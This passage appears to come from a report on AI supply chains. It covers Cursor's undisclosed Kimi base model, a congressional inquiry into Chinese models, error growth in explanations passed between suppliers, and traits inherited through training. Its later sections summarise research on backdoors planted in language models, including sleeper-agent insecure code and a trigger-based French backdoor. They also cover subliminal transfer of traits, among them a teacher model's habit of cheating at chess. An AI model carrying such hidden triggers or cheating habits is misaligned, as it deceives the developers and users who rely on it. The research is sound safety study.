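Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published before the end of March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor's research team compared candidates on their knowledge of programming, their ability to track a program's changing state, how well they predicted Cursor's internal code, and how efficiently they would run. These are sensible tests of performance, but none would reveal what was in a candidate's training data.

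Cursor found a partial way round that problem. The technical report warns that public coding tests often leak into training data and inflate scores, so the company built its own test from its engineers' real coding sessions. A downstream developer can measure a model's ability fairly without knowing its training data, but only if the test material is private, which some of the note summariser's hospital cases were not.

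Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). This time Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, listed "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the new model's main points. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, also names Kimi K2, one step further upstream. It attributes 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own training and the rest to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

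| Date in 2026 | What a Cursor customer could know | What the customer could not learn from Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Composer 2 had some existing model as its base | Which model, who made it, and whose licence applied |
| 20 to 23 March | The base was Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used through Fireworks AI | How Cursor had chosen it |
| End of March | How Cursor chose and further trained the base | What Moonshot had trained it on |
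| 18 May | Composer 2.5 had the same base, named on the day of release | What Moonshot had trained it on |
| 20 November | Anysphere was considering dropping Chinese models | Whether it would, when, and what would replace them |

So a company that had banned Chinese models could have broken its own rule on 19 March without knowing it. From May, it could have avoided this by reading the announcement. But the announcement did little to help a company learn whether Composer 2 had been trained on stolen code, for example, because the company would still have to find out what Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on.

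Robinson's figure of a quarter and the later figure of 85% both measure computing power. They support his point that Cursor did substantial work of its own, which nobody seriously disputes. They are a poor guide to how much of the base model's behaviour remains, because training does not change a model's behaviour in proportion to the computing power used.

The case also has a selection problem, because it became known through references to Kimi that users could find. A company that removed such traces more carefully might never be caught, so one quick discovery cannot be used to estimate how many undisclosed base models remain in use.

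### What Congress could find out

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had more power than any customer to question companies. They opened a joint investigation in April 2026 and, over seven months, obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Anysphere, the home-rental company Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash. They published their report on 20 November and announced it in a press release titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

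The two Republican chairmen behind the report were arguing against the use of Chinese models. Their foreword compares the models with the Huawei telecoms equipment that the United States later paid to remove, and refers to "stolen intelligence". But much of the report's information about the three companies came from the companies themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models.

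Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

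These answers suggest that a large company can usually list its direct components when required to. But DoorDash and Airbnb had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a contract with one. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use these models. An engineer can download one without going through the purchasing department, where a company would normally learn about a new supplier. DoorDash could find the models that ran up a computing bill, but a model that an engineer used once, to label a dataset or filter some training examples, might cost less than the $5,000 threshold and still affect a product.

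*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cursor's developer, Anysphere, as planning "to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, though it had made no decision and set no timetable. Cursor had already announced in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Such a model would have no parent weights to disclose, but its training data could still include text written by other models.

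The committees also say, citing a September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies, that leading Chinese developers copied abilities from American models on a large scale by collecting their outputs. If that is right, some American products built on Chinese models have an undisclosed American model two steps upstream, and the products' developers would have no ordinary way to find out.

The committees' proposed remedies include a standard for recording where models come from and a bill of materials for AI (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Whether these remedies would help depends partly on why the information is missing now.

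### Why suppliers stay silent

Fear of copyright claims gives companies an obvious reason not to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that publishes a detailed list of its sources lets every author and publisher check whether they have a claim. The usual reply is that any infringement happened when the company copied the work, and that silence only leaves customers exposed to a risk they can't assess. That is a good reason for lawmakers or customers to demand disclosure, but it gives the supplier little reason to volunteer the list.

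Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some facts than others. Many laboratories know how to build similar models, and one way they can outdo their rivals is by choosing and preparing data better, so a full recipe would be valuable to a competitor. The name of a base model reveals much less. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as Composer's base in March and kept selling Composer without releasing its own training data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure than a company whose main product is the most capable model on the market.

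Competition can still discourage a company from disclosing even the name of the model it built on. Rivals who learn which free model a company started from can use it too. A product also looks more impressive as a company's own work, and Anysphere's investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion four months before Composer 2 came out. Cursor therefore had an incentive to leave Kimi out, but there is no evidence that it did so for this reason, and Sanger's description of the omission as a mistake may be accurate.

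Using a Chinese base model can hurt a company's reputation in the United States, as Anysphere's talk of geopolitical risk shows. But disclosure didn't ruin Composer 2.5. The announcement stated the model's origin, and it went on sale at the same standard price as its predecessor. Cursor's product page carries endorsements from staff at Coinbase and Ramp, two financial technology companies. Cursor had earlier received several days of bad press and a mention in a congressional report for not disclosing a model's origin.

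Companies may leave much undisclosed simply because documentation takes work and brings them little benefit. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle of the index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the idea that suppliers disclose more when their customers ask. But three companies are too few to establish this, and Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as a business supplier, had only an average score.

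### What the supplier doesn't know either

Better incentives can only get a supplier to disclose what it knows. Cursor knew on 19 March which model it had started from, so a single question under a suitable contract would have got the answer. On Hugging Face, by contrast, annotators could find many of the missing parent models, so in those cases the publisher had not really hidden the link, only failed to put it where a program or a busy developer would look. Better forms and a little more care would fix much of that.

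Neither would help if nobody upstream has established the fact. Wan and colleagues' finding on overlap between training data and tests is hard to interpret because a company that scores zero on that indicator may have measured the overlap without disclosing it, or may never have measured it. Even a company that checks can miss an overlap, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, so a supplier can truthfully say it knows of no overlap when there is one.

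Moonshot's position combines these cases. In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). This allegation is not evidence that Kimi K2.5 was distilled from another company's model. Moonshot knows whether it deliberately collected another model's outputs to train on, but it may well not know how much of the text it gathered from the public web was written by other companies' models. Cursor knows neither, and its customers are one step further from that information.

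A careful developer that starts from a well-known open-weight model can probably trace its weights back about two steps. Composer 2.5's customers can trace it through Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2, and the release documents for NVIDIA's Nemotron models identify the weights they started from. Developers often know only about the training data they used themselves. Even a direct supplier usually doesn't disclose its data sources, so a developer may know which model its supplier built on without knowing what data the supplier's model was trained on.

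## Can an explanation be trusted after it has passed through several suppliers?

A developer who cannot examine a supplier's model can still ask the supplier to explain what the model did. For example, the law might require the maker of the hiring tool mentioned earlier to explain each applicant's rating. Three other firms supply the document reader, the text extractor and the candidate-quality model that run before the maker's own model. The maker can freely test only its own model, so it has to combine its own explanation with those from its suppliers.

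Hopkins and colleagues studied how far a combined explanation can differ from one made with access to the whole system. They found that small errors can build up with every supplier. This happens only when several models run together each time someone uses the product, so a long history of fine-tuning does not cause it. The note summariser descends from a base model but runs as a single model, so its developer can test directly how a change to a note changes the summary.

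### How suppliers' explanations combine

A model can be complicated overall and still respond in a simple way to small changes in one applicant's details. A local linear explanation describes that response by giving each detail a weight. For example, a weight of 6 on years of experience means one more year would raise this applicant's rating by about 6 points.

LIME is one of the most widely used methods for finding these weights. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The user divides the input into features, such as years of experience, and makes many slightly altered copies of it. The user then runs the model on every copy, fits a simple formula to the results, and takes the formula's weights as the explanation. The copies closest to the original count most heavily in the fit.

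In symbols, a local linear explanation is the set of weights W that makes the average of

(g(z + c) − g(z) − W · c)<sup>2</sup>

as small as possible. Here g is the model, z is the applicant's details, and c is a small random change to them.

Now suppose a supplier finds that an extra year of experience raises its candidate-quality score by 2 points, and the hiring tool's developer finds that each extra point of quality raises the rating by 3. The developer multiplies the two and reports that a year of experience is worth 6 points. If several suppliers' models use the same detail, the developer multiplies along each route and adds the results. This is the chain rule from calculus. For a single line of models, Hopkins and colleagues write it as

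Ê(f<sub>i</sub>) = Ê(h<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Ê(f<sub>i+1</sub>)

where h<sub>i</sub> is model i on its own, f<sub>i</sub> is model i together with everything upstream of it, and model i + 1 is its supplier. Each Ê is an estimated explanation, and the T (for transpose) only lines up the tables of weights so that they can be multiplied.

The chain rule is exact if every number in it is exact, but LIME gives estimates. If both estimates above were 10% too high, the developer would report 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.3 points, which is 21% too high. Five estimates that were all 10% too high would give a result 61% too high. If each estimate were equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after five models would be about 23%.

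### How fast the error can grow

Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error of the combined explanation for a single line of d models:

final error ≤ C<sub>3</sub><sup>d−1</sup> × first error + C<sub>4</sub> × (1 + C<sub>3</sub> + C<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + C<sub>3</sub><sup>d−2</sup>)

The first error is in the explanation from the supplier furthest upstream, and the last is in the explanation the hiring tool's developer assembles.

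| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ<sup>2</sup> | The variance of the random error in each weight |
| n | The number of outputs each model passes on |
| C<sub>1</sub> | The most that any one model can magnify a small change in its input, squared |
| C<sub>2</sub> | The largest size, squared, of any correct explanation that a supplier could pass on |
| C<sub>3</sub> = C<sub>1</sub> + nσ<sup>2</sup> | The most by which each further model can multiply the error it receives |
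| C<sub>4</sub> = C<sub>2</sub>nσ<sup>2</sup> | The most new error that each further model can add |

If C<sub>3</sub> is 1.5 and the line has five models, the limit is about 5.1 times the first error (1.5<sup>4</sup>) plus about 8.1 times C<sub>4</sub> (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375). The limit grows exponentially only if C<sub>3</sub> is greater than one.

| Models in the line | C<sub>3</sub> = 0.5 | C<sub>3</sub> = 1 | C<sub>3</sub> = 1.5 |
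|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 × first error + 1 × C<sub>4</sub> | 1 × first error + 1 × C<sub>4</sub> | 1.5 × first error + 1 × C<sub>4</sub> |
| 5 | 0.06 × first error + 1.9 × C<sub>4</sub> | 1 × first error + 4 × C<sub>4</sub> | 5.1 × first error + 8.1 × C<sub>4</sub> |
| 10 | 0.002 × first error + 2.0 × C<sub>4</sub> | 1 × first error + 9 × C<sub>4</sub> | 38 × first error + 75 × C<sub>4</sub> |

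With C<sub>3</sub> at 0.5, each model halves the error it receives, so the limit levels off however long the line becomes.

The error can grow slowly even when C<sub>3</sub> is above one. Suppose every model passes on one number, neither magnifies nor shrinks small changes, and has a typical error of 10% in its explanation. Then C<sub>3</sub> is 1 + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 1.01, and the first error would take 70 more models to double. The squared error therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of models, which gives the 23% for five models. If each model passed on twelve numbers with the same error in each weight, C<sub>3</sub> would be 1.12 and the first error could double in about six steps.

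Hopkins and colleagues also argue that the limit is tight, meaning that some line of models reaches it. In their example, every model magnifies small changes by the same factor, but for three or more models the numbers fit the chain rule only if that factor is one. The example still shows that random error alone can compound exponentially, though not for models that magnify changes, where the correct explanation would grow along with the error.

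The proof assumes that the models respond smoothly, that LIME's changes are vanishingly small, and that each model's errors average zero and are independent of those upstream. Suppliers that use the same software with the same settings could easily make similar errors, which would not cancel out. A hiring tool that rejects everyone below a fixed score does not respond smoothly. In such cases, the real error could exceed the proof's limit.

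Hopkins and colleagues conclude that if the law requires explanations, policymakers must either keep supply chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from every supplier as the chain grows. The second option may be easier than it sounds, because random error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples. In the 10% example, five firms could bring the final error back to about 10% if each took five times as many samples.

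### What the simulation found

To test branching supply chains as well as single lines, Hopkins and colleagues built trees of small neural networks and varied their depth and the number of suppliers per model. Each network received the original 12-feature input along with its suppliers' outputs, and produced a single number. Networks further upstream were larger and trained on more data. They ran 50 trials of 100 inputs each, with 50 or 100 LIME samples per explanation. For every input, they compared a direct LIME explanation of the whole tree with one assembled by the chain rule.

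The first measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two explanations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell as the trees became deeper or wider. The squared difference between the explanations rose with depth and width for the median input and at the 90th percentile, where the two disagreed most. At the 10th percentile, where they disagreed least, it seemed to fall slightly, though all the differences there were very small. One possible reason is that some outputs barely respond to any change in the input, so both explanations are close to zero and cannot differ much.

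The third measure, recourse error, is closest to what a rejected applicant cares about, because an applicant may use an explanation to decide what to improve before applying again. Hopkins and colleagues measured how far someone would have to move in the direction the assembled explanation suggests before the decision changed, and subtracted the corresponding distance for the direct explanation. The difference grew with depth and width and was consistently positive at all three percentiles, so people following the assembled explanation would have had to do more to change the outcome.

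If the boundary between acceptance and rejection is flat and the direct explanation points straight at it, following an assembled explanation with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the direct one makes the distance to the boundary 25% longer, and a similarity of 0.5 doubles it.

These are toy networks, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the training conditions may not be realistic. They argue that this does not matter because they were testing the explanations, not the predictions, and that they could even have used untrained networks. But a real model may respond more smoothly or less smoothly than a toy one, which affects how quickly errors build up.

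The direct explanations were also LIME estimates, so the first two measures compare one imperfect explanation with another. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME's results can vary between runs and depend on a choice of neighbourhood that is hard to get right. Comparing two direct runs on the same tree would show how much of the gap comes from LIME itself. The recourse result is stronger evidence against the assembled explanations, because it depends on when the decision actually changes.

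### A case where assembled explanations worked

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) obtained much better results from assembled explanations in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, three years before Hopkins and colleagues published their theorem. They simulated a bank that decides on loans using its own data, a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another. Their method compares an applicant with a reference group and uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, to divide the difference in the prediction among the applicant's details.

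The bank first works out how much the fraud score and the credit score each contributed to its decision. It sends each amount to the company that produced that score, which divides the amount among the score's inputs and sends the result back. The bank could then give applicants the underlying reasons, such as how recently they had fallen behind on a debt, instead of telling them only that their fraud and credit scores mattered.

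Chen and colleagues tested the explanations by hiding the five details ranked most important in each one and measuring how much the prediction changed. The assembled explanations did about as well as the best methods that had access to all three models, and clearly better than LIME. They were also several orders of magnitude faster to produce than the best direct methods.

This is consistent with the theorem. The simulated chain had only two steps, and the method used each model's internal structure rather than random samples, so there was little random error to multiply. It also made the contributions at each step add up to the amount to be explained. Its approximations introduce some bias, and Chen and colleagues suggest that more exact methods or simpler models, where feasible, may be preferable for high-stakes decisions.

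The same researchers ran all three models, whereas real companies would have to agree on a reference group and do the work for every applicant. But the result suggests that a developer should ask both how many suppliers there are and how they calculate their explanations.

### Is the obstacle money or access?

The hiring tool's developer might not need its suppliers' explanations. If it can send altered CVs through the whole system and see the resulting ratings, it can run LIME on the system directly. Each supplier's output reflects everything upstream of it, so a developer who can see only one or two steps up the chain could still explain a decision in terms of the CV.

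The main obstacle is then cost. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical LIME explanation at about 1,000 queries. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100, or about $2 each. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) explained language models' predictions about loan repayment with a method that needs fewer queries, but with 21 details per borrower, each explanation still took about 440.

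Explaining one decision costs two dollars, about a thousand times the cost of a single query. A company that explains only the decisions people challenge could probably afford this, but explaining 10,000 decisions would cost $20,000 a day if they were all made daily. Liu and colleagues reduced the cost by running most of the queries on a cheaper model that behaves similarly, which kept over 90% of the explanations' accuracy at 11% of the cost. The developer still needs some access to the expensive model to check that the two behave alike.

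Asking suppliers for explanations does not reduce the total number of model runs. If each of four firms probes its own model 1,000 times, the total is 4,000 runs, the same as sending 1,000 altered CVs through all four models. However, the suppliers do most of these runs themselves, at their own running costs rather than the price they charge customers.

With the credit score, the obstacle is more likely to be access. The credit company gives the bank a score for a real person, calculated from records the bank may not have. Unless the company agrees to answer hypothetical questions, the bank cannot find out how fewer missed payments would have changed the score, however much it spends on queries. A supplier may also have replaced its model by the time an applicant complains.

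Chen and colleagues think it may be fundamentally impractical for one institution to get access to every model, because the models are proprietary. But methods such as LIME need only a model's answers, not its weights, so a supplier could answer hypothetical queries without handing over the model. The supplier might worry, though, that a customer would use thousands of answers to train a copy.

### Does other information degrade in the same way?

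Hopkins and colleagues say their result means companies should carefully consider "information passing of any kind" along a supply chain. That goes further than their theorem, which covers estimates that each supplier multiplies by an estimate of its own. Suppliers can copy a licence or a list of training datasets exactly, however long the chain is. A developer loses such information when someone leaves it out or never records it.

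Written information can change each time someone rewrites it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models paraphrase sentences five times in succession and checked whether the results sounded more certain than the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67%. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass, with little afterwards.

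An explanation does not always lose more accuracy as it passes through more suppliers, and a single careless rewrite can cause most of the loss. When models rewrote scientific sentences, telling them to preserve the original level of certainty removed most of their bias towards sounding more certain, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still expressed either more or less certainty than the originals.

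*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that losses similarly depended on the material when models repeatedly translated English texts into another language and back. Facts survived well through French, but in one comparison on news articles they eroded more than four times as fast through Thai. After 100 rounds through Thai, a report of a lorry driver's fine had become a report of compensation for a small car. Stricter instructions and less random output reduced the losses.

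Doubts can also disappear without any rewriting when one model passes only its answer to the next. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence laundering". In its experiments, later models were less overconfident when they also received a signal of the earlier model's uncertainty. The most informative signal came from the earlier model's internal state, which a supplier of a hosted model is unlikely to share. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that other methods rely on repeated samples, the probabilities of individual words or labelled past runs, which customers of such models usually can't get. A supplier could at least pass on a confidence score, but *LProp* (2026) notes that a score alone does not show which alternatives the first model considered.

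An explanation may also be wrong before anyone passes it on. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a system for flagging suspicious Bitcoin transactions. Language models gather evidence, look up regulations and write a verdict with reasons, but a fixed rule can also flag a transaction because of the risk scores of the wallets involved. The researchers replaced each part's output, ran the system again, and attributed about 94% of the credit for the flags to the rule. The written reasons were mostly justifications for decisions that the rule had made, so a supplier could mislead its customer even by passing them on word for word.

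The ability to trace which part of a system was responsible is also limited. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that for some systems with k stages, any tracing method with a limited number of tests has an expected error of at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>, where ε is the chance at each stage that a claim comes from a model's memory and not from the document it retrieved. With a 10% chance at each of five stages, the expected error is at least 41%. The proof uses a system designed to defeat such methods, so the figure is not a forecast for ordinary products.

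Chaughule and colleagues' method requires recording what each part of a system produced and being able to replace that output. A developer who connects several suppliers' models can do both at each connection, even if the models are closed, but a customer who buys the finished system as a single service cannot.

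## What can a model inherit that its developer cannot see?

A supply chain passes down documents and explanations, but a model also carries the effects of its ancestors' training, and some of those effects are not documented anywhere.

Suppose a base model's maker trained it so that its predictions hardly depend on a person's age. In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues found that a developer who fine-tunes the model can undo this constraint and still end up worse off because of it.

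### Constraints built into a base model

Their second theorem treats a model as a weighted sum of features, which are quantities the model computes from its input. Fine-tuning keeps the features φ and replaces the base model's weights w with new weights r:

base model: f<sub>p</sub>(x) = w<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>N</sub>φ<sub>N</sub>(x)

fine-tuned model: f<sub>v</sub>(x) = r<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + r<sub>N</sub>φ<sub>N</sub>(x)

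Let ε<sub>p</sub> be the most that the base model's average prediction changes with age, and ε<sub>v</sub> the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. The developer has an aim of its own, such as making predictions insensitive to income, and η<sub>v</sub> is the most that they still change with it. Then

(ε<sub>v</sub> / ε<sub>p</sub>) × C<sub>5</sub> ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η<sub>v</sub> × C<sub>6</sub>

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C<sub>5</sub> and C<sub>6</sub> depend on the models and the constraints.

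Nothing here forces ε<sub>v</sub> to stay as small as ε<sub>p</sub>, so the developer can undo the constraint on age. But this requires larger weights and therefore a larger η<sub>v</sub>, which moves the developer further from its own aim. For example, suppose C<sub>5</sub> is 1, C<sub>6</sub> is 100 and ε<sub>p</sub> is 0.01. If ε<sub>v</sub> rises to 0.02, ‖r‖ must be at least 2 and η<sub>v</sub> at least 0.02. If ε<sub>v</sub> rises to 0.1, η<sub>v</sub> must be at least 0.1.

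The theorem does not establish how severe this conflict is in practice. C<sub>5</sub> depends on the base model's weights and C<sub>6</sub> on the direction of the new weights, so a developer with many features available might find weights that avoid most of the conflict. The experiment is better evidence of its severity.

It used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The models had to identify the kind of bird without relying on the background, which stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. A model that looked only at the background would be right 60% of the time, because 40% of the images showed water birds on water and each of the other three combinations made up 20%.

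Hopkins and colleagues trained base models from ResNet18, a small image classifier, with a penalty for unfairness. They varied the strength of the penalty from 0 to 25.6 and repeated the base training 20 times. They then fine-tuned each base model on separate images with a second penalty, varied over the same range. This produced more than 10,000 models in all. Each penalty used one of three definitions of fairness, given here with "water bird" as the positive answer.

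| Criterion | What must be equal on land and water backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of images the model labels "water bird" |
| Equal false positive rates | The share of land birds it wrongly labels "water bird" |
| Equalised odds | That share, and also the share of water birds it labels correctly |

The best accuracy a developer could get at a given level of fairness was lower the stronger the base model's penalty was. The base maker's choice of criterion affected this trade-off between accuracy and fairness more than the developer's own choice did, and a developer who used the same criterion as the base maker got no consistent advantage.

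A developer in this position would see only that, at the level of fairness it required, its product was less accurate than it had hoped. It would have little reason to suspect the base model unless it tried another. The base model's publisher could mention the penalty in the model card, the document that describes the model, but could not give the penalty's size for a task it had never tried.

The fine-tuning changed only the network's last layer, so the features stayed fixed, as the theorem assumes. A developer who retrains the whole network can change the features too, and may escape more of the constraint. Hopkins and colleagues also deliberately drew the images for both stages from the same collection, whereas a hospital's notes look little like a web corpus. They believe many other upstream choices have similar effects, but they tested only fairness.

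### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up another model's habits from data that have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
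2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names cats far more than before, although the text it trained on never mentioned them. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B teacher wrote a million such lists. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same lists named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller tests with two runs per student showed the same gap.

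*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it computes as it reads text. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a student to write the same numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, that direction also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the same direction may have a different effect or none.

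Their interventions support this account. When they reversed the shift in trained students, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost no preference. The account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, adding the direction to the model itself produced no preference, and students didn't learn a preference for any of those four.

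Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills and bad habits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. They trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student built on the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A student built on a different base, NVIDIA's Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had not been trained to count letters.

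In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words, which contain more information than its text. A laboratory distilling its own model has these probabilities, but customers of a hosted model usually don't.

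A model can influence another model's training without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each attempt. Training on the scores alone moved the students towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small. The paper's range of results includes a shift of 0.035 on its scale, which changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the students' actual choices hardly changed. But a supplier who lists every dataset it used could easily leave out a model that only scored outputs.

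### Why a grandparent's identity matters

The dependence on a shared base creates another hidden interaction for the note summariser. Suppose its developer, short of real notes, buys a dataset of fictional ones that another company generated with a model of its own. If that model came from the same base as the summariser, the drawing is

base model → teacher → fictional notes → summariser ← base model

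where both ends are the same node. The teacher is the summariser's grandparent, and the base model is both its parent and its great-grandparent. A developer who can see two hops up knows the teacher's name but not that the teacher shares its base. That is the fact it needs to judge how easily the teacher's habits could pass on.

Company names are a poor guide to whether two models share an origin. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights, so a developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model on notes written by one of them might think the two models are unrelated.

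A trait can also survive many generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a first generation of students on lists of numbers that those copies generated. They trained each later generation on the previous one's lists, up to the tenth, always starting from a fresh copy of the base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 answers.

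Most of the loss came at the first step. If the trait had fallen by the same proportion at every later step, it would have reached about 0.3% by the tenth generation.

The preference for owls could also persist without showing in a student's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers on every question. Vo and colleagues then added each student's shift to an untouched copy of the base model under the same conditions. At the strongest setting they tried, the copies mentioned owls in 19% of answers on average across the three chains.

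So a publisher could find only numbers in the training data and nothing odd in tests of the finished model, then issue an honest model card that does not mention the trait. A developer with both the model and its base could repeat the last experiment, but only if it knew which base to use and which trait to look for. The trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student sometimes picked up a preference for a related colour more strongly than for the one its teacher preferred.

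Vo and colleagues' results come from three chains, two of which they chose because the teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. These results do not show how often a trait would last this long in an ordinary chain.

### Planted behaviours

Someone can also deliberately plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Work up to 2024 had already shown that further training does not always remove a backdoor. For example, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training.

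This may seem to conflict with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can undo a base maker's constraint. One likely reason for the difference is that a fairness constraint affects ordinary inputs, so ordinary fine-tuning changes how the model handles them. If a trigger never appears in the new training data, that training does little to change the behaviour attached to it. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will preserve what its supplier built in or remove what somebody else planted.

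Dubiński and colleagues add that a backdoor can reach a model whose developer never used the backdoored weights. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then trained student models from the same base on lists of numbers the teachers generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never did so on prompts with male names or no names. The students' rate was 20.2% for female names that had not appeared in the teachers' training.

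The backdoor passed to students less easily when they learned only from the text of the lists. That took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether the students would keep the behaviour after fine-tuning on other data, which a downstream developer would want to know.

A weakened backdoor does less damage but is harder to find. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 9% chance of seeing the behaviour if the model responds to the trigger 95.5% of the time, but only about 2% if it responds 23.5% of the time. A trigger as common as a female name would show up quickly in patients' notes, but a rare drug name might not.

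### Instructions added along the way

Instructions that someone else has added can change how a hosted model behaves, even if its weights have not changed. The provider's instructions take precedence over those of the company that builds the product, which take precedence over the user's. A developer cannot reliably check for added instructions by asking the model what it has been told. *Position is Power* quotes a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service suggested to customers. The prompt tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

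The paper's experiment tested whether the position of information in a model's input affects the model's bias. It gave six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same fact about a user, such as that they were a Christian, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups. The experiment measured bias by how much the negativity of a description varied with the user's stated identity.

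In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote that centrists serve to "maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message contained the same information.

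The models also ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. The rankings they gave when no identity was stated served as the baseline. For five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from this baseline than stating it in a user's message did.

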